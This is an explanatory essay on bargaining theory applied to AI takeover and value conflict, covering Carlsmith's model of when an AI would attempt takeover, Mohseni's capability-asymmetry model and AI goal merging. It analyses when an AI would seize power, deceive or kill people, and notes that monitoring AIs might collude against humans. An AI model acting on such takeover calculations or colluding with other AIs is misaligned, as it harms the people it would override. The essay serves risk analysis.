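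- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying to people or killing them.
- The probability of success is the AI's own estimate of its chances.
- Failed-takeover aversion is how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails.

The gap between the first two is roughly the stake. Inhibitions and the fear of failure are reasons not to fight. According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI takeover assumes an AI so capable that it could succeed very easily and by many methods. It could then find a method that none of its inhibitions rule out, and it would have no reason to worry about failure. Its choice would depend only on whether it preferred the world after a takeover at all, so even the last 1% of what it wants could be motive enough.

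If a takeover can fail, the size of the AI's stake matters a great deal. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and leaving people in charge is worth 1 − d, where d is the stake. An AI with no inhibitions should then attempt a takeover only if its probability of success is above 1 − d. With a stake of 0.01, it would need to be more than 99% sure of success. With a stake of 0.9, anything above a 10% chance would be enough. Value fragility therefore matters most for an AI that might fail, because an AI that was certain to succeed would have reason to try even if its stake were tiny.

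Sharing power has a similar effect. If people offered an even split to the AI with a stake of 0.9, and it trusted them to honour the deal, peace would be worth 0.55 to it, so it would need a 55% chance of success before an attempt made sense.

Carlsmith adds that how much an AI wants to take over depends on the kind of takeover available to it. Someone might like to be handed a peaceful and flourishing kingdom but have no interest in one they could conquer only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that needed allies with different values would also have to share what it gained with them. He also discusses a common example in which an AI wants a single paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking the paperclip exists. This plan is much less appealing if there is a 1% chance that the attempt would end with the paperclip destroyed.

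In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett argued that even a small downside can outweigh the benefits of a violent takeover. He added that as takeover becomes easier, its benefits compared with compromise can shrink too. The bargaining model supports this, because an agent that is almost sure to win can get almost everything through a deal and would gain very little more from a war. Another commenter replied that Barnett was in effect denying that takeover would be easy. Barnett answered that something can be possible and easy without being rational.

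Like Carlsmith, Barnett pointed out that people with different values already live together. He argued that if such differences were enough to cause violent takeovers, there would have been many more of them. But this is weaker evidence about very unequal agents, because hardly anyone in history has been able to seize everything while losing almost nothing.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that a superintelligent AI could gain such an advantage if AI abilities increased very quickly, but he thinks this may be avoidable. In a later version of the framework (2025), he notes that slightly weaker AIs would already exist when the first superintelligence arrived, and could help to secure computer systems and watch over it. Relying on them is also risky, because the AIs might join forces against people. He also compares the problem with crime, which societies prevent both by making it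 hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. In the model, the first approach lowers p and raises c, and the second can lower the stake.

How much the loser suffers depends on its own stake. If both agents have a stake of 0.03, an agent that loses completely still keeps 97% of the value of its best future, minus any damage from the fighting. But the stakes can differ. If an AI has a stake of 0.01 and the people it might overthrow have a stake of 0.9, the AI could cause them an enormous loss for a tiny gain.

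With the same numbers, it might take little to protect people. Even if the AI were certain to win, it would rather leave people in charge than fight if its losses from fighting exceeded 0.01. People's safety depends on how much the AI would gain by winning and how much they could make it lose in a fight, and their own stake doesn't enter the calculation.

### A peaceful deal can still be a bad one

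A fair test of a peaceful deal is whether it leaves the weaker side better off than before the two sides met. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining theory doesn't guarantee this. It guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what that side would get without a deal, and a powerful opponent can push that far below what the weaker side had before.

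In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as before only if their leverage exceeds the share of resources they need to maintain their old standard of living. Their leverage is the share of the AI's potential output that depends on their cooperation, plus the share they could destroy if bargaining failed. For instance, if people needed 10% of the resources but the AI depended on them for only 5% of its output, and they could destroy only another 3%, no deal acceptable to the AI would give them enough.

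When an AI no longer needs people and they can't hurt it, what happens to them depends on how much it cares about them. Mohseni models the AI's utility as a weighted average of its own goal and human welfare, with weight α on human welfare. For the AI to leave people the share of resources they need, α must be at least κx/(κx + b). Here κ is how much the AI could achieve towards its own goal with all the resources, x is the share that people need, and b is their welfare before AI, which is about 0.63 in the version of the model Mohseni uses for computations.

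If people need a tenth of the resources, the required weight is at least 0.14 when κ is 1, 0.61 when κ is 10 and 0.94 when κ is 100. Mohseni cautions that a particular value of α is meaningful only relative to the units used to measure the two kinds of welfare, but the required weight rises with κ whatever the units. As the AI becomes more capable, giving up each unit of resources sets back its own goal more, so it must care more about people to give up the same amount.

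This is another way strong optimisation can make a small difference in values matter a lot. An AI with α = 0.9 puts only a tenth of its weight on something people don't value. If the value it gets from that thing can grow without limit while human welfare can't, that tenth will eventually dominate the AI's choices.

The required weight grows towards 1 only under what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. It stays well below 1 if the AI's own goal is easy to satisfy, or if technology reduces the resources people need as fast as it increases the AI's uses for them. If the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, they would lose nothing by failing to reach a deal. Mohseni grants all this but doubts that people's need for land, food and energy can keep shrinking for ever.

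### Agreeing about morality but serving different people

So far the stake has come from disagreement about what makes a future good, but two agents can have a large stake even when they agree about that. Suppose A and B hold the same moral views, but each also wants resources or power for its own principal. A's utility is (1 − k) times a shared good, such as the welfare of everyone alive, plus k times the share of resources or power held by A's principal. B's utility has the same form, with B's principal in place of A's. The shared good and each principal's share range from 0 to 1.

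In A's best future, the shared good is at its maximum and A's principal holds everything, so A scores it at 1. In B's best future, the shared good is just as high but B's principal holds everything, so A scores it at 1 − k. A therefore has a stake of k in which future comes about, and so does B. If k is 0.9, the two agents have as much to bargain about as two utilitarians with almost opposite ideas of pleasure, even though they would give the same answer to every moral question.

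Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment that correspond to the two parts of this formula. Direct alignment, like intent alignment, concerns only what the AI's operator wants, while social alignment takes account of everyone the AI affects. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged. It does what its operator, Mark, wants, and he keeps it running even after learning that it increases political polarisation. Better engineering can't remove the conflict between Mark and everybody else, even if it makes the AI more loyal to him. Korinek and Balwit think this is a task for governance.

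The conflict can arise even in small groups of well-meaning people. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), Geoffrey Miller imagines a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and an AI that advises a military platoon whose officers and soldiers all want to win and survive but have different careers, families and attitudes to risk. The members' interests in any such group partly overlap and partly conflict, and agents acting for different members would take on those conflicts, as agents that haggle for different users already do.

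One commenter replied to Miller that the world could be improved in ways that would please almost everyone, and that this was all he wanted from an aligned AI. Miller agreed in principle but doubted that people would recognise such improvements, since they can't even agree to fund serious research into extending life. In effect, they disagreed about how large k is. The commenter thought the shared part of what people want was large enough to work with, while Miller thought most people underestimate how much they differ.

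More power can raise or lower the stake. Suppose k = 0.03 and technology makes a principal's share worth 100 times as much, while the shared good can't rise any further, perhaps because every disease already has a cure. The agents' stake then rises from 0.03 to about 0.76. If instead the shared good becomes worth 100 times as much, while each principal soon has all that anyone could want, even agents with k = 0.9 have a stake of only about 0.08. Agents that agree about morality are therefore more likely to clash if their principals' private wants keep growing after their shared aims have been met.

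The balance between the two parts also affects the cost of fighting. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the shared good and nothing else. With k = 0.03, each agent would lose 0.194, more than six times what it could gain by winning. With k = 0.9, each would lose only 0.02, because neither cares much about what the war would destroy. The last row of the table has this cost and stake, and there A would accept no less than about 48% and B would concede no more than about 52%.

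## How much can each side get from a compromise?

The deals in the previous section only divided the stake, and their only advantage over a coin toss for everything was that they avoided the losses from a fight. Two agents can often do better, because some futures are very good for both even though neither likes them best. The size of the gain depends on the shape of the Pareto frontier.

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes a bargain between two friends with different moral views. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, but he doesn't think animals matter morally and eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to the poor. Neither would have made the change for its own sake, but each thinks the bargain makes the world better by their own moral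 views, which makes it an example of *moral trade*.

Ord's own definition is a little wider and covers any trade that differences in moral views make possible. For instance, Victoria could pay a stranger to give up meat. It also covers trades between two people who hold the same moral theory, if that theory tells each to put her own family first. Agents that agree about morality but serve different principals are in much the same position.

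### When there is a good middle course

Suppose a world has several features, such as happiness, knowledge and complexity, and each agent's utility is a weighted sum of them. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) represents each agent's weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature. The angle between two agents' arrows is smaller when their priorities are more alike.

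If there is also a fixed budget, so that the squares of the amounts can add up to no more than 1, each further unit of a feature uses more resources than the last. The recommender system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example had a limit of this kind. If both arrows have length 1, an agent does best by moving the world as far as possible along its own arrow, which scores 1. If the other agent chooses the direction, the first agent scores the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. If they settle on the direction halfway between, each scores the cosine of half that angle.

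| Angle between the agents | Other's best future | Coin flip | Middle course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.985 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

One of Tomasik's examples compares a utilitarian who cares only about happiness with someone who gives happiness a weight of 0.94, knowledge 0.19 and complexity 0.28. The angle between their values is about 20 degrees.

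The middle course does well because the first step away from an agent's favourite future barely lowers that agent's score. When the two arrows are 60 degrees apart, turning the world 5 degrees from A's arrow towards B's lowers A's score by 0.004 and raises B's by 0.07. Treutlein (2023) makes the general point in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that an agent that has so far pursued only its own goals can begin to help another with no marginal loss to itself. How much help it can give before its losses grow varies. If the frontier bends very sharply near the agent's favourite, they grow almost at once and there is hardly any trade.

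At small angles, a coin flip loses each agent half its stake on average, while the middle course loses it only about a quarter. But agents this similar have little at stake, so they gain little from compromise. At 10 degrees the middle course improves on the coin flip by 0.004, compared with 0.12 at 60 degrees.

Tomasik's main example is a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them, even if that means destroying most habitats. Each side scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so a winner-takes-all contest is worth 50 to each. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. Tomasik supposes that this might be about 60% as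 good as victory for the ecologists too, so both would get 60 for certain.

A weaker side can gain too. Tomasik draws a curved frontier for the same dispute and gives the welfarists only a 20% chance of winning. Under a standard bargaining rule, the welfarists get about 34 from a compromise instead of 20, and the ecologists get about 88 instead of 80.

The cosines in the table also apply to the bell-curve scores discussed under stronger optimisation. Suppose two agents' scores are normally distributed with correlation r, and the agents pick the option with the highest total, which is a simple way to merge their goals. Each then expects a fraction √((1 + r)/2) of what its own favourite would have given it. That is 98.7% at a correlation of 0.95, 87% at 0.5 and 71% at zero. With no correlation, a search of a million options would give each agent an option about 3.4 standard deviations above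 average instead of 4.9, because a list that long includes a few options that are excellent by both standards.

### When both sides want everything

Suppose instead that each agent wants all the resources for its own purpose, that its values are *linear* in resources (twice as much is always worth twice as much to it), and that the two purposes are incompatible. If each agent values its own use of all the resources at 1 and the other's use of them at v, an even split is worth (1 + v)/2 to each, the same as a coin flip for everything, and the Pareto frontier is a straight line.

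Tomasik imagines a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser. If they divide the universe two to one, each gets the share it would have expected, on average, from fighting at two-to-one odds. The deal's only benefit is that they avoid the losses of a fight.

Only a *hybrid* use, which serves both purposes at once, can improve on the even split, and only if it is worth more than (1 + v)/2 to each agent. Tomasik's example is a staple designed to hold paperclips. The staple maximiser wouldn't ordinarily fill its staples, but it could offer to in return for more than a third of the resources. If the paperclips took up no extra room or metal, a universe of filled staples would satisfy both agents completely.

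In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views *resource-compatible* if some use of the same resources would almost fully satisfy both. This can be true even when each view's favourite use is nearly worthless to the other. If hedonists care only about bliss and other people care mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If that society were worth 0.9 to each side, both would do better than the 0.5 that each would get from dividing the resources.

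A hybrid can more easily improve on an even split when the two sides dislike each other's projects, because the split is then worth less to both. Ord describes two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher, who each plan to donate $1,000, Rebecca to a campaign against a gun control bill and Christopher to a campaign for it. The donations would cancel out, so v is −1 and the even split is worth nothing to either of them. Any use of the money that both consider even slightly good would be an improvement, and they agree to give all $2,000 to Oxfam.

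The bargain still works if the two donors disagree a fair amount about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, they should still accept as long as they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in their own campaign. In 2012 the website Repledge planned to match Republican and Democratic donations in this way and send the money to charity. It closed before making any trades, which Ord attributes to unresolved legal questions.

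At the other extreme, if v is 0.95, a hybrid has to be worth more than 0.975 to both sides, and even a perfect one would add only 0.025. The hard case is in between, where each side finds the other's use worthless but not offensive. Both sides then have a lot to lose, and a hybrid must be worth more than half as much to each side as its favourite.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such hybrids will usually exist for views that are linear in resources and don't discount the future. If each view's best use of resources is very specific, a compromise probably won't achieve much more than the two sides would by using their own shares separately. One reason to expect this, given in a footnote in Forethought's longer edition of the essay, is that value per unit of resources probably has a fat tail, so the vast majority of experiences give less than half as much value per unit as the best ones.

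Suppose there are a trillion possible uses for the universe, and each of two agents rates only a thousand of them at more than half the value of its favourite. If the two lists are unrelated, the chance that they share even one use is about one in a million. With bell-curve scores, the lists would be much longer because the hundredth-best option is nearly as good as the best, so even unrelated agents could each get 71% of the value of their favourite. With heavy tails, the option with the highest combined score is usually one agent's favourite rather than a compromise.

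This argument is weaker if the agents can design hybrids deliberately, as the designer of the paperclip-holding staple did, or if their lists overlap because the agents reason alike. The argument is also a guess about what the best things are like, and nobody has a list of those things to check it against.

### The narcissism of small differences

Similar agents can find it harder to reach hybrids than dissimilar ones do. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow the phrase "narcissism of small differences" for this effect and give an example. Annie and Bob agree that worship matters most but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie's view seems much closer to Bob's than to Claudia's. But Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so they have little to trade, whereas either of them could probably strike a good bargain with Claudia.

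The table uses invented numbers to compare Annie and Claudia with Red and Green, whose weights for joy and satisfaction were 51 and 49. The two agents in each pair control equal shares of the resources. Annie and Claudia's hybrid might be a forest full of shrines.

| Pair | Value of the other's ideal world | Even split | Best fair compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and Green | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
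| Annie and Bob | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Annie and Claudia | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Two sets of values can have similar descriptions but different payoffs. Changing one name in a full description of Annie's values would turn it into a description of Bob's, yet Annie has as much at stake as she would against a paperclip maximiser. Red's and Green's values also differ by a small change in description, but each still gets 96% of the possible value from the other's ideal world. Claims that two agents have "almost the same values" are usually about descriptions, while the arguments about conflict depend on payoffs.

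The arrows in the earlier model measure closeness in payoff if the features are the right ones. Annie and Bob point in the same direction if worship counts as one feature, but they are 90 degrees apart if worship of each god is a separate feature. Even then, the squared budget would let them reach 0.71 each, because the first prayers to either god would take few resources. The example limits them to 0.50 each only because every unit of worship takes the same amount of resources.

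The budget can affect the stake as much as the values do. Red and Green have a stake of 0.04 when each unit of resources produces one unit of either good. With the same weights under a squared budget, they are only about 2 degrees apart and their stake falls to 0.0008.

A later model in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) suggests why people with similar ambitions might compete for the same resources. In the model, "bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want the same distant galaxies for something incompatible, which might be only a different notion of flourishing. "Easygoers" want a pleasant Milky Way and don't much mind what happens elsewhere. Bodhisattvas can satisfy easygoers while giving up little, but they have to divide the distant galaxies with the rivals. Bodhisattvas and rivals are incompatible partly because both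 care about remote places and times and can always use more resources.

Similar values can also make it hard to tell whether a trade achieves anything. Ord points out that Victoria has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. He calls this *counterfactual trust*, and contract law doesn't help with it. Shoppers needn't worry about it, because a greengrocer would almost certainly not have given the vegetables away. Friends have more reason to wonder whether the other would have acted anyway, since they already want to help each other, and two agents that share most of their aims might have the same difficulty.

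The effect limits what Annie and Bob can gain by trading, but both would still do better by sharing the resources than by fighting over them.

### When a modest share is enough

Some wants can be mostly satisfied with limited resources. Suppose an agent's utility is proportional to s/(s + 0.01), where s is its share of the world's resources, and it gets no utility from the other agent's share. Half the resources then give it 99% of the utility it would get from all of them. A tenth gives it 92%, and a hundredth about half.

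The next table compares an even split with a coin flip for different kinds of agent. Each agent values having everything at 1 and having nothing at 0, so the stake is always 1.

| How value grows with resources | Half the resources | Coin flip for everything |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of the share | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| In proportion to the share | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With the square root of the share | 0.71 | 0.50 |
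| As s/(s + 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The agents in the last row consider each other's ideal worlds worthless, but a compromise still gives each of them nearly everything it wants. They would have little to fight over even if value fragility were entirely true of them. The agents in the first row would rather gamble than share. Tomasik's example is someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, so one enormous brain is better than two half its size. He thinks such agents are rare.

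Moorhouse and MacAskill describe what such a compromise might look like on a cosmic scale. Most people might want a recognisably human utopia, while a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach, both get very nearly the best future they can imagine. Groups could also trade because they differ in which places or materials they prefer, how patient they are, or how much they mind risk.

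Only one side needs to have limited wants for a deal to be attractive. Tomasik compares this to insurance, which insurers sell because they can bear losses that would ruin a customer. For example, someone who wants a single immortal copy of herself would trade a small chance of owning the universe for near-certainty of getting the copy.

The parties may have to agree early. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit everyone only while the future is uncertain. For example, a homeowner can't insure a house against lightning that has already struck it. Similarly, two agents in the last row of the table would both accept an even split before a coin toss, but the winner would have little reason to accept it afterwards.

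The engineer Eric Drexler thinks the prospect of abundance makes people more willing to share. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), he considers two actors who value resources on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling is worth the same. If each holds half of the total today and technology increases it by 50%, an even division multiplies each actor's holdings by 1.5, while seizing 90% of everything would multiply the winner's by 2.7. On the logarithmic scale, the even division gives 41% of the gain from seizure. If the total grows a thousandfold, the multiples are 1,000 and 1,800, and the even division gives 92% of the gain from seizure.

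If an actor that tries to seize 90% and fails is left with only what it has today, the attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 41% in the first case and above 92% in the second.

Drexler acknowledges some limits to this argument. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between getting half of the total and getting nine-tenths is the same however large the total is. It shrinks only relative to the gain from today's position, so the argument requires people to treat the whole expansion as a single decision. If growth came in small steps, people could quarrel over each one. Some people also want status or power over others, and a larger total does little to satisfy people who want more than their neighbours have.

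A deeper difficulty, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill, is that very rich people will soon have met the wants that can be fully satisfied, and will spend most of their further wealth on wants that can't. Those wants could be altruistic, but someone might also want to collect as many galaxies as possible. Suppose an agent's first unit of resources meets all its ordinary needs, which is worth 1 to it, and every unit, including the first, is worth another 0.001 as a collector's item. Half the resources would then give the agent 99.5% of the value of having them all if there were 10 units, but only about 50% if there were a million.

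Abundance can therefore straighten a sharply curved frontier. Drexler's argument works best for agents whose wants all run out or grow at most logarithmically. Billionaires give away roughly $50 billion a year, which Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate is only about 6% of the income their wealth could earn. Great wealth doesn't seem to have exhausted their other uses for money, but this is limited evidence, and owners of galaxies would be far richer.

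### Goods that everyone values a little

A compromise between agents with linear values may still work if they share a lesser interest. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Everyone who cares about it benefits when it exists, whoever pays for it.

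In the essay's main example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", meaning whatever all of them value, perhaps civilisations of happy people. They care a thousand times more about their own simulations than about the same amount of consensium, and not at all about other people's simulations. Acting alone, each would choose simulations. If they all agree to make consensium, each gets a million galaxies of it, and values each one a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own simulations, so everyone ends up a thousand times better off.

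Such a deal has to meet the same condition as a hybrid, but the condition is easier to meet with more agents. Suppose N agents have equal resources and none values another's private project. Working separately, each gets 1/N of what it would get from having everything. If they all switch to a shared good that each values at m per unit, compared with 1 for its own project, each gets a fraction m instead. The switch is worthwhile if m is above 1/N, which is a half for two agents but only a millionth for a million. Forethought notes that a hybrid can at most double what two traders with linear values get, since neither can do better than having everything its own way.

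Such deals are still possible when some wants have diminishing returns. In a second example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion equally. They have basic needs with diminishing returns, a linear taste for private projects, and a much weaker linear taste for consensium.

| Arrangement | Basic needs | Private projects | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
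| All coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

With the utility function that Forethought uses, compromise raises each person's score from 260 to 505, even though nobody becomes more generous. The score rises because each dollar a person gives up is matched by a dollar from every other person, which makes the shared good ten billion times cheaper for each of them.

The result depends on how people respond to that price. Some people spend a fixed fraction of their money on good causes however much those causes achieve, so they wouldn't spend more. People might also prefer a narrower deal. For example, a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times more than consensium would rather coordinate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people.

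Large groups also have a free-rider problem, because each person would like the others to contribute to the shared good while they carry on with their own project. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would fail as soon as one person refused, but if it needed only 90% of them, each person would be tempted to hope they were in the other 10%. People might even change their values to avoid being asked to contribute. Forethought hasn't found a voluntary scheme that solves this and thinks taxation is the best method so far.

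Free-riding is less of a problem for two agents than for a million people, because a contract between two can require both signatures, and neither can hope to get the shared good without contributing. But the shared good must be worth more than half as much to each agent as its own favourite, while a million people could gain from one worth far less. Suppose the two utilitarians with different favourite experiences each value their own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0.01. Dividing the galaxies equally would give each of them 0.505. If both valued a third experience at 0.6, filling the universe with it would give each of them 0.6. If the best experience they could agree on were worth only 0.4, they would do better to divide the galaxies and leave each other alone.

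## Can two agents merge their goals into one?

Two agents that have found a good compromise still have to carry it out, and while they remain separate, either can stop cooperating. They could avoid this by *merging*, or replacing their two goals with one agreed goal, usually a weighted sum of their utility functions. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) described how two AIs might do this. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, check that it will do so, and hand over all their information and assets to it.

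Dai started from companies, which can cooperate either by trading or by merging. Companies that trade keep paying to negotiate and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger removes some of these costs but adds others, because managers and staff have their own aims and need supervision. An AI built to pursue the agreed goal would have no other aims, so its makers would need to check it only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

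Whether two agents do better to merge or keep trading depends on how long their partnership will last and how much each has at stake. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent loses 0.001 a year by trading, on the scale where its own best future scores 1, and loses 0.01 once by checking a merged AI. Merging is then better for any partnership that lasts more than ten years. But the check could fail. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the new AI will serve only B. If A has a stake of 0.04, and a fair deal would have given it half of that, its expected loss from this risk is 0.001, the same as from a year of trading. With a stake of 0.9, its expected loss is 0.0225, more than from 22 years of trading. Agents with a small stake can therefore accept a less careful check, at least if the danger is that the new AI will favour one of them. An AI that served neither would be a disaster however similar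 the agents were.

Dai reasoned that if merging really is more efficient, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left. Minds that couldn't merge this way but could rewrite themselves might all adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party checking that each had done so. That process might stop at two large groups, because nobody outside them would be left to act as the third party.

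### Harsanyi's theorem

A weighted sum may look like an arbitrary way to combine two goals, but a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a good reason for it. Call a complete plan for what to do in every situation a *policy*. If two agents have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, then a policy is on the Pareto frontier exactly when it maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utility functions. Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives this from a more general result. The main step is geometric:

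1. Plot every policy as a point on a graph, with A's expected score on one axis and B's on the other.
2. A machine can choose between two policies at random, so every point on the straight line between two available points is available too. The region of available points therefore has no dents in it.
3. At any point on the frontier of such a region, one can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum.

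The theorem covers every efficient arrangement, including trade. If two agents traded so well that neither could gain without the other losing, they would act as some merged agent would have. Merging can't improve on perfect trade, but it might get closer to the frontier than actual trade does, and use fewer resources.

The theorem does not determine the weights. As Critch notes, a policy that maximises A's utility and ignores B is also on the frontier, although B would never agree to it. The agents also have to agree on a scale before the weights mean anything, because doubling all of an agent's scores doubles its influence on the sum without changing its own choices. One solution is to score each agent's best future at 1 and a worthless world at 0. Even then, there are rival standards for choosing the weights, and the agents could disagree about which to use.

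When two agents have nearly the same values, a quarrel over how to weight their goals matters little. Suppose their utility functions never differ by more than e, and the merged agent gives A's utility a weight of w and B's a weight of 1 − w. The merged utility then never differs from A's by more than (1 − w)e. An agent that lets another choose for it loses at most twice the largest difference between their utilities, so A loses at most 2(1 − w)e by letting the merged agent choose.

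If e is 0.02, A loses at most 0.02 with equal weights and at most 0.024 if its weight falls to 0.4. Two such agents could settle the weights by tossing a coin, and neither would have much reason to object to the result.

The limit depends on a cap that holds for every outcome. The next table covers other kinds of difference. The first two rows follow Tomasik's model, which represents each agent's values as an arrow and gives resources a squared budget. The last row describes Annie and Bob, who worship different gods and each want all of the same resources for their worship.

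| Pair | Equal weights | Weight of 0.6 for A (or Annie) |
|---|---|---|
| Values 10° apart | 0.996 each | 0.998 for A, 0.995 for B |
| Values 60° apart | 0.87 each | 0.92 for A, 0.80 for B |
| Annie and Bob | Any division is equally good | 1 for Annie, 0 for Bob |

With equal weights, an AI that served Annie and Bob would have no reason to prefer one division of the world to another. With a weight of 0.51 for Annie, it would give her everything. No weights make it prefer an even split, so Annie and Bob would have to add something to their agreement. They could choose the weights at random, which amounts to a coin flip for the whole world. Critch suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves. If the AI valued each further temple to the same god slightly less than the one before, it would build equal numbers for both.

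A merged agent can also come to favour one goal after it learns which is easier to achieve. Suppose Annie and Bob merge with equal weights before they know whose temples will take fewer resources to build. A unit of resources will build two temples for one of them but only one for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who gets two. If they divided the resources equally, each would expect 0.75 temples per unit shared. The merged AI would build only the easier kind, so each would expect 1. Both should prefer the merger in advance, though they know that one of them will end up with no temples.

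### Agents that expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the agents have the same beliefs. Critch studied what happens when their beliefs differ. His result is counterintuitive, so an example helps.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole one at 30 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Each knows what the other believes, but neither has changed their mind. Halving the cake gives them 20 each. Suppose they instead tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. By their own forecasts, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an equal share.

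Critch proves that no robot with fixed weights can match the bet for both of them. If Alice's weight is between a third and two-thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever colour it sees. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. Dai's original message proposed averaging the two agents' beliefs as well as their utilities. With equal weights, a robot built this way would also halve the cake, and both owners would have given up a deal they preferred.

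In general, a machine on the Pareto frontier uses each owner's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that owner. It also multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, so the owner who predicted better gains priority. If both owners had the same beliefs, their weights would be multiplied by the same number and the ratio would never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

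Suppose the weights are equal and something happens that A had thought 90% likely and B only 10% likely:

1. A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
2. B's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
3. The ratio is now 9 to 1, so rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives 0.9 and 0.1.

In the cake example, a red cake would give Alice these weights. Giving her the whole cake would then score 0.9 × 30 = 27 in the weighted sum, and halving it would score 20.

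A second surprise of the same size would make the ratio 81 to 1. Milder disagreements also compound. If A assigns a 60% probability to each of ten independent events, B assigns 40% to each, and all ten happen, the ratio reaches about 58 to 1. B could lose nearly all its influence over the merged agent even if no one cheated.

How much the shift in weights matters depends on the stake. If the agents have exactly the same utility function, the shift is ordinary learning, because the machine comes to rely on whichever set of beliefs has proved more accurate. If their utility functions differ by at most 0.02, an agent whose weight has fallen to 0.1 still loses at most 0.036, provided the two agents now agree about the future. But an agent in Bob's position relative to Annie would lose everything.

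*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule on a small simulated frozen lake, where an agent moves from square to square. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of slipping in the wrong direction.

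In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned round after eight successful moves and went to goal 1. Eight successes are about six times more likely if moves never fail, as the first principal believed, than if they slip a fifth of the time, so the ratio of weights had shifted about sixfold in the first principal's favour. In a world where moves could slip, the first move slipped. The first principal had thought this impossible, so that principal's weight fell permanently to zero.

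Desai and colleagues also worked out what the losing principal would expect at each point. Its expectations stayed high until the agent turned away from goal 2, then fell sharply. They point out that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation then. Dai's version of merging gives the loser little opportunity to do this, because both agents have already handed over their assets. But two countries that share a powerful AI might still be able to switch it off.

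The rule also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn from him, and might even give up some of her weight in return for what he knows. Critch leaves other problems open. For instance, the agreed policy may give one side less than it could get alone. Alice also has a reason to exaggerate how well she would do without a deal, so that Bob will offer her a higher weight, and either of them might misreport their beliefs.

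### Law or merger

Powerful AIs could live in peace by merging or by following shared law. The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law To Values*, argued that shared law matters more to people than shared values. He suggested that someone choosing a country to retire to would look for low prices, people they like, and protection from theft and violence, rather than at how its citizens answer surveys about values. When robots become vastly more capable than people, people will be in much the same position as retired immigrants. If the robots keep the peace with people by the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on their property in a very rich world, even if they found its purposes strange.

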